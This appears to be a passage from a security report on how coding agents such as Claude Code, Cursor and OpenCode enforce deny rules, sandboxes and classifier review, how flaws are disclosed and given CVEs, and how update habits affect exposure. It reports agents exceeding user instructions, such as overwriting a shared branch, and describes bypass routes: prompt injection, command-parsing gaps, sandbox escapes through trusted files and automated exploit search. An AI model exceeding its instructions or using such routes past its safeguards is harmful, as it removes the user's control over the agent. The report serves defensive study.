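Deny lists also leave out many of the restrictions that developers want. Yan identified 870 security rules in 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files, which contain written instructions for Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% of these rules had an equivalent among Claude Code's built-in controls, depending on how strict a match Yan required. A rule against running a named command translates easily into a deny rule, but "Never commit secrets" doesn't, because the built-in rules don't inspect the contents of a commit. The percentages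 apply only to the rules Yan's search found, which were about two-thirds of the security rules in the files. Even so, they suggest that a deny list could have no gaps by Chen and Lin's definition while most of the project's security rules still depend on the model to follow written instructions.

Larger surveys of agent configuration have looked for faults other than incomplete deny lists. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, scanned 3,171 repositories and found problems in 15.4% of the 2,660 complete agent setups. Their scanner made a mistake because of a documented exception in the permission rules, and the automatic audit meant to catch such mistakes made the same one. Any program that judges thousands of rules, including one that tests whether deny lists are complete, has to account for exactly how each version of each tool applies them.

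Many projects may have no deny list at all. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found declared permission limits in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, although its detection method was fragile. It also found that 10.1% of the configuration files it tracked were exact copies of files in other repositories, even after adjusting for forks. If projects also copy deny lists, the lists in Chen and Lin's sample are not all independent, and one popular template with a gap could account for many of the failures.

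The same paper reports that developers never revised 58% of agent configuration files after first committing them. By contrast, Roy revised one deny list four times in five weeks.

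## How the flaws are found, reported and numbered

Someone who finds a flaw in a coding agent has to tell the vendor, and the vendor has to fix it and tell users. Public records include only the flaws that went through most of those steps.

### Who finds the flaws

Sometimes an ordinary user finds a flaw by accident. In July 2025, a Cursor user's agent started a forbidden program. The user's forum post, *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, gave the exact version of Cursor but said "Not sure how to reproduce" under the steps to reproduce the bug. The person who replied forwarded the report to Cursor's team. Reports like this are useful because they show a rule failing in everyday work, but they cover only failures that people can see. This user noticed because a server started up, but might not have noticed if the agent had only read a forbidden file.

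Other reports come from people who look for flaws and hope to be paid. Many companies run bounty programs, which reward private reports and often credit the finder. For example, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes a CVE record that credits a named reporter with finding a prompt-injection flaw in the code-hosting platform GitLab. The record's links to the technical report require special access, so the public can't see how the flaw was found.

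The bounties are modest. In *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman said they had received about $50,000 in total from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor. They list 48 reports on those companies' products, so the average was roughly $1,000 per report.

Researchers also look for the same weakness in many products. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents, whose names they withheld while vendors worked on repairs. They ran each agent with a proxy that recorded its exchanges with the model, gave it prompts designed to trigger particular tools, and watched for changes in its settings. They then studied the code, starting with the open-source agents. The closed products had a similar structure, which made them easier to reverse-engineer. Two agents kept part of their code on the vendor's servers, so the researchers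 could only observe how that part behaved from outside.

The disclosure table in *Takedown* lists 15 issues in five of the agents. Five are errors in command parsing, including both issues that had received CVEs. The table marks three as duplicates, meaning that someone else had already reported them, though the paper's text mentions only two. If other researchers could find the same flaws independently, attackers probably could too, so a vendor can't assume that a privately reported flaw is secret.

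Reading source code can reveal faults that ordinary testing is unlikely to trigger, such as the limit on long commands that Adversa AI found in Claude Code's leaked code.

### Automated searches

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) automates both the reading and the testing, using two AI agents. The first, the Analyzer, searches a project's source code for routes by which outside input could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command, and records each candidate with the code that supports it. The second, the Exploiter, tries the candidates on an isolated copy of the running software and revises attempts that fail. A separate program checks whether the harmful effect occurred, so the result doesn't depend on either agent's own report.

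The researchers tested the system on 72 known flaws in 12 open-source AI projects, without telling it what the flaws were:

| System and task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Analyzer: find the known route in the code | 71.8% |
| Exploiter: exploit a flaw after receiving a description of it | 88.0% |
| Full system: find and exploit the flaw | 59.3% |
| Codex: find and exploit the flaw | 38.4% |
| Codex with the same token budget as the full system | 46.3% |

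Both systems used the same model, GPT-5.1-Codex, so AgentXploit's advantage came from how it organised the work and, in part, from using more tokens. In 92 of its 216 runs with the default budget, Codex declared itself finished without a working exploit, and in 88 of those it had budget left.

AgentXploit's success rate averaged 59.3% but varied widely between projects. One project supplied 22 of the 72 flaws, and in the first of three runs AgentXploit succeeded on 86.4% of those and 48.0% of the rest. Finding a flaw was harder than exploiting it. The Analyzer missed the route in 20 of that run's 29 failures.

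The benchmark covers AI software in general, but some of the flaws in it closely resemble those in command gates. In one case from AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, the check examined only part of the command that the shell ran. Codex found one consequence of this mismatch, and the Analyzer found two others. This could affect repairs, because a developer who knows about only one consequence may block it without fixing the cause.

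AgentXploit also found eight vulnerabilities outside the benchmark's target list, but some of its candidates were false alarms. Liang and colleagues checked all five that it proposed for one project, and two were not real. Five candidates are too few for a reliable error rate, but if around two in five is typical, someone has to sort through many wrong reports.

At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants described duplicate reports, false positives and hallucinated findings from AI tools, and said that small open-source projects were doing much of the extra work. OpenCode's reporting policy, *Security*, prohibits AI-generated reports and threatens to ban anyone who submits one. This is understandable for a small team, but it could also exclude a correct finding from a system like AgentXploit.

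The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is less drastic. It would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their models find in other people's software. A human must validate each finding, and the company must supply evidence that others can reproduce. The software's supplier gets 72 hours to obtain a number elsewhere.

### One report from private notice to CVE

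CVE-2026-22812, a flaw in OpenCode, has an unusually well-documented history, though it was not a deny-rule flaw. OpenCode automatically started a web server that required no password. Other programs on the machine, or a website the developer visited, could use the server to run commands.

1. **Private notice.** On 17 November 2025 the finder emailed an address given in the security policy of a related OpenCode repository. According to GitHub's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026), the advisory on the flaw, nobody answered.
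2. **Confirmation.** A maintainer who posts as thdxr on Hacker News, a discussion site unrelated to the news outlet The Hacker News, later explained that nobody monitored that address. The main repository had no security policy, which thdxr called "ultimately our fault".
3. **Fix.** The team repaired the flaw in version 1.0.216, as soon as it heard of the problem, according to thdxr.
4. **Advisory.** The project published its notice on GitHub on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the first email.
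5. **Number.** OSV's *CVE-2026-22812* identifies GitHub as the organisation that assigned the CVE. The record rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10.

The finder followed a published policy and still reached nobody, so a vendor that doesn't respond may not have seen the report. thdxr said the team was receiving hundreds of issues a day at the time and was still learning how CVEs worked. OpenCode's policy now directs finders to a private form on GitHub and gives an email address to use if nobody acknowledges the report within six business days.

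GitHub could assign the number because it is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to number flaws within a defined scope. Many vendors are authorities for their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the authority with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, the first opportunity to assign a number. If the flaw is public and that authority declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, another authority must assign a number within another 72 hours.

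A finder can also request a number directly from MITRE, an authority of last resort, if the supplier won't ask for one or can't be reached.

These 72-hour limits apply to flaws that are already public. While a report is private, a vendor can fix the flaw quickly but take much longer to number it.

### What a CVE count measures

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman made more than 81 reports across about two dozen products and found that most large vendors fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVEs. By the time of the talk, the reports had led to only 18 CVEs, including reserved ones, for which an authority has set aside a number but not yet published a record.

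Their tables list 43 reports and nine CVEs for file access flaws, 26 reports and seven CVEs for command injection, and 13 reports and one CVE for sandbox escapes. Ten of these 17 CVEs were still reserved, so a search of the public database would have found few of them.

Adding the three tables together for some of the products gives these totals:

| Product | Reports | CVEs, including reserved |
|---|---|---|
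| Claude Code | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 13 | 3 |
| OpenAI Codex | 10 | 0 |
| Kiro (Amazon) | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 0 |
| Google Antigravity | 5 | 0 |
| Roo Code | 3 | 2 |
| Cline | 2 | 2 |

Codex looks safer than Cline, an open-source coding agent, if judged by CVEs alone, but the same two researchers reported five times as many problems in Codex. The report counts aren't a fair ranking either, because the researchers may have spent more time on the best-known products, and one report may describe a much worse flaw than another.

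A product can legitimately have fewer CVEs than reports. The CVE rules call for separate numbers only when developers can fix flaws independently, and products that share the same vulnerable code share one number. But those rules probably can't explain why ten reports on one product led to no CVEs. Vendors' decisions about what to number, and how quickly, are a likelier explanation.

A high CVE count can therefore mean that a vendor is conscientious about publishing flaws, that its command gate is weak, or that researchers are paying it close attention. At the CVE Program's forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security attributed part of the growth in total CVEs to the growing number of organisations that can assign them. TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recently became one of these organisations, having sought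 the role as part of its work on AI agents.

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman conclude that a coding agent with few CVEs probably still has vulnerabilities, and their own reports support this for the products they tested.

### The OpenCode flaw fixed without an advisory

In October 2026 a flaw in OpenCode drew attention because it had no CVE. Pillar Security found that a malicious or hijacked MCP server could run code on a developer's machine (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In*, 2026). An MCP server is an outside service that gives an agent extra tools. The attack worked only on Windows, including its built-in Linux environment, and only when the developer started signing in to the server.

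Pillar reported the flaw privately on 29 August. On 28 September Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, released version 1.18.33, which fixed it. The developers described the change as a refactor, meaning a reorganisation of code that doesn't alter what it does, and the release notes did not mention a security flaw. Anomaly did not publish an advisory or request a CVE. Pillar disclosed the flaw on 19 October and proposed a severity score of 9.8.

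Pillar's main complaint concerned users who hadn't updated. The firm warned that vulnerability scanners and automatic alerts would not identify affected installations, according to *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026). These tools generally depend on published records, so a company relying on them would have had no signal to update.

Anomaly did answer Pillar, saying that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. Its security policy likewise places servers the user has configured "outside our trust boundary". The argument is that a developer who connects an agent to a server has chosen to trust that server, much as someone who installs a program trusts its author.

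That argument is weaker for a server that becomes hostile after a developer connects to it, as can happen when its domain name changes hands. A nearly identical flaw in another program, mcp-remote, received a CVE in 2025, which also supports Pillar's position. Anomaly has published advisories for other flaws in OpenCode this year, so it doesn't object to advisories in general.

Pillar's score of 9.8 seems a little high for an attack that requires the developer to start a sign-in. The score of 8.8 for OpenCode's earlier web-server flaw accounts for a required user action. If a CVE had been issued, it might have belonged to a different product, because the unsafe code was in a widely used package for opening web browsers. The package's developers had already fixed the problem in a later version, but OpenCode was still using an older one.

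None of this explains why Anomaly didn't say in the release notes that the update closed a security hole. It could have done so without agreeing that the hole deserved a CVE.

### Whether a bypass that needs prompt injection deserves a CVE

Other vendors besides Anomaly have turned down reports because of how the attack begins. Vendors told Lee and colleagues that some of their findings, which are not among the 15 in the table, were intended behaviour and would not be fixed. The researchers attribute this largely to their threat model, in which the user sets off the attack, for instance by asking the agent to read a web page that contains hidden instructions. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman also found that some people don't consider it severe when prompt injection makes an agent run a program.

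The CVE rules partly support such vendors. Under these rules, an authority should not treat a well-documented change from the default settings as a vulnerability if an authorised user made it. A developer who turns off approval prompts has made such a change, and Anthropic tells users that "Claude Code only has the permissions you grant it". Authorities should also avoid numbering ways around a safeguard that is inherently imperfect. OpenCode goes further in its policy, describing its whole permission system as a "UX feature" that helps users stay aware of what the agent is doing. Under that policy, a bypassed deny rule might not be a vulnerability, although Ashkenazi and Tsukerman list a reserved CVE for a command-injection flaw in OpenCode.

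Researchers answer that the harm is severe and that ordinary user actions can lead to it. Lee and colleagues point out that searching the web or copying a repository can be enough. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability is also broad. It includes behaviour that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and a deny rule is an explicit policy. Under the program's rules, an authority that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign a number, so that people can at least refer to the problem.

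Authorities have often assigned numbers to such flaws. Both Cursor allow-list flaws with CVEs in the earlier table required prompt injection and auto-run mode. In August 2026, GCVE listed CVE-2026-78379, a flaw that let a crafted prompt bypass the human consent step in a set of Amazon agent tools.

Under the rule about imperfect safeguards, a way around a safeguard normally doesn't count, but a specific vulnerability in its implementation can. This exception suggests assigning a CVE when a gate parses a command incorrectly and so fails to apply a rule that covers it, but not when the user's list omits the command, because the tool then did what the user told it to.

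Permissive settings are a good reason not to count a flaw as a vulnerability when the user has switched off the protection that failed. For example, OpenCode's web server received a CVE when it still started by default, but users now have to turn it on themselves, and the project's policy no longer counts anything the server does as a vulnerability. This reasoning is much weaker for deny rules in Claude Code. Anthropic says they still apply in `bypassPermissions` mode, so a user who turns off prompts but keeps a deny list hasn't agreed to let the denied commands run.

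If a flaw can be exploited only through prompt injection, that is a better reason to lower its severity score than to withhold a CVE number. Deny rules are supposed to work even when someone has misled the model, so a flaw that appears only then is still a failure of the rule. A CVE number also doesn't imply that a flaw is urgent. Several speakers at the CVE Program's forum stressed that the system identifies vulnerabilities and leaves others to decide which to fix first.

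The CVE Program is working on clearer guidance about when flaws in AI products, including prompt injection, should receive CVEs. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the program, describe a draft playbook for this from its AI Working Group. The group observed that most problems arise in the applications built around models, and command gates are part of those applications. The Board has also discussed how ambiguous decisions about CVEs can be for software in general. In one dispute it reviewed, one authority initially saw no vulnerability in a researcher's report, and a second authority published the CVE record.

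## How vendors repair the flaws, and what each repair leaves open

A vendor that accepts a report can fix the command gate so it applies the user's rules more accurately, or change the product to rely less on the gate. Anthropic has kept deny rules and patched them many times, while Cursor removed its deny list. Both have also added a sandbox and a classifier.

### Repairing the gate

One repair is to make the gate parse a command as the shell does. Anthropic's Claude Code does this for PowerShell. It builds a syntax tree, which identifies which words are commands and which are arguments, and checks each command separately. A forbidden command then matches its rule wherever it appears in the line.

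But a gate can parse the shell's grammar perfectly and still lack information that the shell will have only when it runs the line. For example, the shell replaces an asterisk with the names of matching files, and a file's name can look like an option that makes an otherwise harmless program delete something. The command doesn't show which names the shell will find, so in manual mode Claude Code asks before running certain programs with a wildcard, even if it would normally treat the command as read-only. It also asks when a command changes certain special shell variables, to guard against the kind of problem behind Cursor's flaw with shell built-ins. Both precautions work only if Anthropic has listed the right programs and variables, so the parser can also fail because a list is incomplete.

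A second repair is to apply deny rules to every part of a compound command. Claude Code skipped this check for very long commands in April 2026. Anthropic has also applied the principle to saved approvals. When a user permanently approves a compound command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five, instead of one rule for the whole line. It also ignores rules that compare the raw command field with a pattern, because a compound command could get past them, and warns the user at startup.

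This repair checks only the parts of a command line that the gate can find, so it misses commands inside a script or behind an unlisted wrapper. It also blocks more legitimate work, as Roy found, because one forbidden part stops the whole line.

The third repair is to fail closed. The earlier examples involved shell syntax that Claude Code couldn't interpret reliably, but Anthropic has since applied the idea to missing approvals. According to Anthropic, scripted runs with no permission mode set have started in manual mode since version 2.1.302, whereas some could previously start in auto mode. Claude Code now denies any call in these runs that needs approval, unless the user has provided a rule or a program that approves it. In auto mode, Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server is responsible for reviewing it and returns no verdict.

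Failing closed helps only when the gate detects that its analysis has failed. In the Mistral Vibe and Roo Code flaws, the gate returned a definite but wrong answer, so a rule for uncertain cases would have made no difference. Each harmless command that the gate refuses also gives users another reason to turn the protection off. Claude Code still asks the user to approve Bash commands that it can't fully parse, which is only a partial repair because people readily approve prompts.

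### Retiring the deny list

Retiring the deny list in favour of an allow list, as Cursor did, means that a command the user forgot about leads to a prompt instead of running. But the allow list had flaws of its own, and users no longer had a precise way to forbid one command. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the editor now has three modes:

- Auto-review runs calls on the allow list, runs other shell commands in a sandbox when possible, and sends the rest to a classifier.
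- Allowlist runs only the calls the user has listed and, if the sandbox is on, shell commands that work inside it.
- Run Everything runs every call.

None of them has a deny list for commands. The closest substitute is a block instruction, a plain-English sentence describing what the classifier should lean towards blocking. This might not help the Cursor user whose agent kept starting a server at inconvenient times. The classifier reviews only calls that haven't already run from the allow list or in the sandbox, and the server might work in the sandbox.

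Cursor still has a built-in protection that stops the agent from deleting files automatically, including with `rm`. This is in effect an ask rule written by the vendor, so Cursor hasn't entirely stopped trying to recognise dangerous commands.

### Moving enforcement to a sandbox

A sandbox applies its limits while a command runs. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file or contact another machine, so the wording of the command makes no difference. If a Python script tries to open a forbidden file, the operating system blocks the attempt, even if the file's name does not appear in the command that started the script. The same limits apply to any programs the script starts.

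Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and a program called bubblewrap on Linux to set these limits. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each requested host.

Turning on the sandbox also strengthens file deny rules. Claude Code adds the paths in those rules to the sandbox's own limits, so `Read(./secrets/**)` then applies to scripts that could otherwise ignore it. But the sandbox's file settings don't govern the built-in Read tool, as the University of Vermont points out. If someone blocks a file only in those settings, Claude Code can still read it in the most obvious way, with the Read tool.

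Claude Code's sandbox has several other gaps, most of which come from its default settings:

- It is off until the user turns it on, and it doesn't work on Windows except through Windows' built-in Linux environment.
- If it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. A setting called `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead.
- Sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and keys, unless the user denies access to them.
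- The file tools, hooks and local MCP servers all run outside it.

By design, the agent can also ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox when the sandbox caused it to fail. In manual mode, the user has to approve the retry unless an allow rule already covers the command. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the retry runs without a prompt, and sandboxed commands can also reach hosts that the user hasn't approved. Someone who turns on the sandbox to make `bypassPermissions` safe therefore gets much less protection than they probably expect. The stricter settings `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` and `strictAllowlist` prevent these retries and connections.

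Network limits are imprecise because the proxy checks where a connection goes but by default doesn't inspect its encrypted contents. If a command can reach GitHub to download a package, it may also be able to send data to someone else's account there. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` can create this risk. Its list of permitted domains starts empty, whereas Cursor's default list includes GitHub and dozens of other developer sites. Cursor's list lets ordinary installations work without configuration, but it also gives a compromised agent more places to send a stolen file.

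Anthropic now describes the sandbox more cautiously. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* said that even after a successful prompt injection, "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure", and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* described such an injection as "fully isolated". By October, Anthropic was warning that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". The May page already listed several of the same limitations, but the earlier promise of security went too far. For fully unattended work, Anthropic now says that the shell sandbox isn't sufficient by itself and suggests also running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine.

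### Adding classifier review

Classifier review is meant for actions that a fixed rule can't judge well. For example, the same command to delete a folder may be what the user asked for in one case and a serious mistake in another.

Anthropic runs its classifier in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully, mainly to clear false alarms. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` instructions and the agent's actions, except simple lookups. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also leaves out the results of the agent's actions, because injected instructions usually appear there.

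This design handles some cases that defeat text matching. For example, if the agent proposes to delete a folder whose name is stored in a shell variable, the classifier blocks the deletion if it can't work out what the variable contains. The agent can then try again with the folder's actual name.

Anthropic has published several measurements of the classifier:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% |
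| 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out sensitive data | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands shown to paid testers | Missed 11%; the testers missed 86.4% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after Anthropic improved the classifier | Missed 7%, down from 12% |

The first three results date from early 2026 and the others from August. The 17% figure is the most relevant to accidents because it comes from real agent actions, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the history of a shared branch.

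The classifier did far better than the paid testers in Anthropic's August article, blocking 800 commands that a tester approved and missing only six that a tester refused. These figures imply that 110 of the commands, about one in ten, got past both. Asking a person as well would have helped very little in that experiment, though Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

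Apollo, an AI safety company, tested a classifier repair by giving Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and withholding another. On the withheld set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. An update can also make a gate worse, but its developers can usually write a test for each repaired case and check that it still passes. It is harder to know what else a repair has changed when the repaired component is a model.

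OpenAI and Cursor also use classifier review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent in Codex that decides, in place of the user, whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the classifier they developed for Cursor. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode are interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from internal use and on artificial dangerous cases. They don't report how many dangerous actions it missed, so the published figures show that it rarely interrupts people but don't show whether it is safe.

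Cursor's classifier can read project files before deciding. Gomes and McPeak consider this necessary because a command that starts a script doesn't show what the script does. Anthropic's classifier has to rely on what the agent wrote earlier in the session. Reading the script gives Cursor's classifier better information, but an attacker may have written it, so the classifier probably sees some of the hostile text that Anthropic tries to keep away from its own. Neither company has published a test of both approaches against the same attacks.

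Gomes and McPeak also looked for actions that their classifier allowed on some runs and blocked on others. They took this inconsistency as a sign that the instructions were unclear, and revised the instructions. A deny rule doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same result for the same command until someone changes the rule or the program.

### Claude Code and Cursor compared

By late 2026, both products start most new users in a mode that uses a classifier, but they differ in what happens before the classifier runs.

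| | Claude Code, auto mode | Cursor, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Order of checks | The user's rules, then automatic approval of reads and project edits, then the classifier | Allow list, then sandbox, then classifier |
| Deny rules for commands | Yes, and they also apply in every other mode | No; written instructions guide the classifier |
| Sandbox for shell commands | Optional | Used when the command and platform permit |
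| Network access in the sandbox | No hosts until the user or classifier approves them | A built-in list of developer sites, plus any the user adds |
| Reading files outside the project | Allowed, though Claude Code asks the first time | Allowed, unless the user turns on a stricter setting |

Cursor made Auto-review its recommended default in version 3.6, on 29 May 2026. It added the stricter setting for reading files on 1 October. Before then, Cursor had no mode that asked before the agent read files outside the project.

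With default settings, Cursor protects better than Claude Code against a harmful command that nobody anticipated. Cursor's sandbox limits what the command can do, and its classifier reviews the command if it needs more access. Claude Code would rely on its classifier alone unless the user had turned on the sandbox. Cursor says its classifier "can make mistakes", so the sandbox is an important second protection.

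Claude Code is better than Cursor for someone who knows exactly which command they want to forbid. Its deny rules still apply when the user turns off prompts, while Cursor's Run Everything mode has neither a sandbox nor a classifier. The difference partly reflects what each company expects of its users. Claude Code's strongest configuration combines deny rules, a strict sandbox and auto mode. It appears to be safer than either tool's default, but only someone who has read a lot of documentation would set it up.

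### Whether a deny rule is a security boundary

These designs reflect a disagreement about what a deny rule is for. Some people think every bypass is a defect that the vendor should fix, because users rely on the rule. Others see the rules as a convenience and depend on isolation for security.

People rely on rules, especially if they have turned off prompts, and Anthropic's advice about "a hard guarantee" encourages them to. A vendor that regards such rules as a convenience has less reason to fix them quickly or to tell users when they fail. This is a risk with OpenCode, which describes its permission system as a "UX feature".

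Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* compares filtering commands to whack-a-mole and argues that developers should make sandboxing "the primary security control". The security firm had found ways past the approval step in three popular agents, all of which automatically approved commands classed as safe. The firm's examples concern allow lists, but the same reasoning applies at least as well to deny lists, which let through any command they don't match. The long series of repairs to Roo Code, Cursor and Claude Code supports the argument.

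Anthropic warns that a command rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and points users to the sandbox, but it also keeps fixing flaws in the rules, including ones it could easily have dismissed as unusual.

Sandboxes have flaws too, so those repairs are still needed. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar Security reported in July 2026 that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity could get around their sandboxes by writing files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later used. Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws reported to them, and OpenAI paid a bounty. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws hard to exploit, and it did not patch them.

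Claude Code's sandbox addresses this kind of problem by blocking writes to certain project files, such as editor settings and the scripts that Git runs automatically. This is another deny list, and it will be incomplete if Anthropic overlooks a file that a program outside the sandbox uses without checking. Vendors that move enforcement to a sandbox therefore still have to find and fix omissions.

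A sandbox makes the job of protecting a file smaller. A command deny list has to cover every program that can read the file, while a sandbox can deny access once for every program that runs inside it. The sandbox needs a list of exceptions only for places where the agent may write. The July reports are a good reason to keep fixing sandboxes, but not to think that matching command text is just as good.

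Some restrictions also can't be expressed as limits on files and hosts. If a sandboxed agent can push to a project's repository, the sandbox can't distinguish a push to a test branch from a push to the main branch. A deny rule can block the usual form of the command, and a classifier can take the user's request into account. The strongest protection is a server setting that rejects unapproved changes to the main branch, because it applies whatever happens on the developer's machine.

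As with CVE numbers, it makes sense to count a bypass as a defect when the vendor's documentation says the rule covers the command, but not when the user's list omits the command. But the vendor writes the documentation, so it could avoid responsibility for a bypass by listing it as a known limitation. That would be fair for a script that opens a file by itself, but not for a parsing mistake that the vendor could fix.

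The table shows what each layer can stop when it works as intended.

| Layer | Accident | Hostile command | Secret file | Network transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command deny rule | The usual form of a listed command | Only forms the rule matches | Only listed ways of reading it | Only listed programs |
| File deny rule | Access to the named file by file tools and recognised commands | The same access | The same access, but not a script that opens the file itself | Nothing directly |
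| Sandbox | Changes outside the permitted folders | The same changes, however the command is written | Reading by any sandboxed command, if the user has denied the file | Connections to hosts that aren't permitted |
| Classifier review | Many actions that go beyond the request | Many harmful commands, including unfamiliar ones | Some attempts to expose the contents, but often not the reading itself | Many attempts to send sensitive data to an untrusted place |

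## What installing updates quickly does and does not protect against

A vendor's fix protects only users who have installed it. Installing it sooner shortens the exposure window, the time during which an installed version has a flaw that someone could exploit. But users control only the part of that window after the fix is released, and no update fills the gaps in a user's own deny list.

### The parts of the exposure window

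A user is exposed from the time they install the first version that contains the flaw, which may be long before anyone notices it. After someone reports the flaw, the vendor needs time to write a fix, and users can't shorten that. Once the vendor releases the fix, the user or their employer decides how soon to install it. At some point the vendor usually publishes an advisory, which attackers can read too. The time from advisory to installation is therefore the riskiest part of the delay. It normally falls within the time from fix to installation, so adding the two would count it twice.

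Cursor's flaw with shell built-ins, CVE-2026-22708, shows how long a vendor can take to release a fix. The finder, danusminimus, writes in *Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)* that Cursor received the report on 11 August 2025 and acknowledged it that month. In September, Cursor called the problem a "systemic issue" and said it had two major projects under way. The fix came in January 2026, at least 143 days after the report, so even users who installed it immediately had spent months on a version with a flaw that Cursor knew about. During that time, users could protect themselves only by changing their settings, such as going back to approving every command.

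The time between a fix and its advisory also varies a great deal:

| Flaw | Fix released | Advisory or public record | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54131 | 29 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 3 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59829 | 19 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 14 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-25724 | 14 January 2026 | 6 February 2026 | 23 |
| Mistral Vibe, CVE-2026-109429 | 12 September 2026 | 13–16 October 2026 | 31 to 34 |
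| Claude Code, CVE-2025-66032 | By 13 September 2025 | 3 December 2025 | At least 81 |
| Claude Agent SDK, CVE-2026-96620 | 17 July 2026 | 16 October 2026 | 91 |

The date for CVE-2025-66032 is an inference. Snyk's *Arbitrary Argument Injection Affecting @anthropic-ai/claude-code package, versions &lt;1.0.93* (2025) lists 1.0.93 as the fixed version, and Snyk's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code vulnerabilities* dates a later release, 1.0.113, to 13 September.

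The Claude Agent SDK for Python, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, had the longest interval. When an application resumed an earlier session, the SDK passed the session's ID to Claude Code without checking it, and Claude Code could interpret a crafted ID as a command-line option. Security NEXT's *「Claude Agent SDK」に引数注入の脆弱性* (2026) explains that an attacker could use this to run commands and bypass the SDK's permission controls. Cornelißen notes that the flaw affected only applications that accepted session IDs from outsiders, for example in a web address.

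In all six cases, the fix came out before the advisory. People who update automatically therefore often have the fix before most attackers have heard of the flaw.

But the weeks before an advisory aren't entirely safe, because an attacker can look for the fixed flaws by comparing the old and new versions or reading the release notes. Backslash Security read the notes for Claude Code and found more than 30 security fixes from April to early June 2026 that Anthropic had listed in its update logs but not publicised, according to CyberScoop's *AI’s constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* (2026). One of them repaired a safeguard against catastrophic deletions.

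### One user on three schedules

Suppose a developer restarts their tools every day and can choose between three habits: letting updates install automatically, updating on the first of each month, or updating the day after an advisory appears. For three of the flaws above, the developer would have stayed exposed for this many days after the fix came out:

| Habit | Claude Code, CVE-2026-25724 | Mistral Vibe | Claude Agent SDK |
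|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, with a daily check | Up to 1 | Up to 1 | Up to 1 |
| On the first of the month | 18 | 19 | 15 |
| The day after the advisory | 24 | 32 to 35 | 92 |

Waiting for advisories gives the worst result in every column, even though it feels like the most attentive habit. Someone who updates monthly without reading advisories has each fix before its advisory comes out.

The monthly figures depend partly on how soon the next update falls after a fix. Someone who updates once a month waits about 15 days on average and up to 31, so following advisories works better when they appear within about two weeks of the fix. A developer who followed advisories would have been exposed to Cursor's CVE-2025-54131 for only four days. OpenCode's MCP sign-in flaw never had an advisory, so the same developer would have had nothing to act on until news reports appeared 21 days after the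 fix.

These figures exclude the time before the fix. Cursor took five months to fix the built-ins flaw, much longer than the delay a user would have avoided by updating automatically instead of monthly.

### How a fix reaches an installation

Whether a tool updates itself depends on how the user installed it. The advisory GitLab published for the second symbolic-link flaw included Anthropic's notice that users on standard automatic updates already had the fix and that everyone else should install it.

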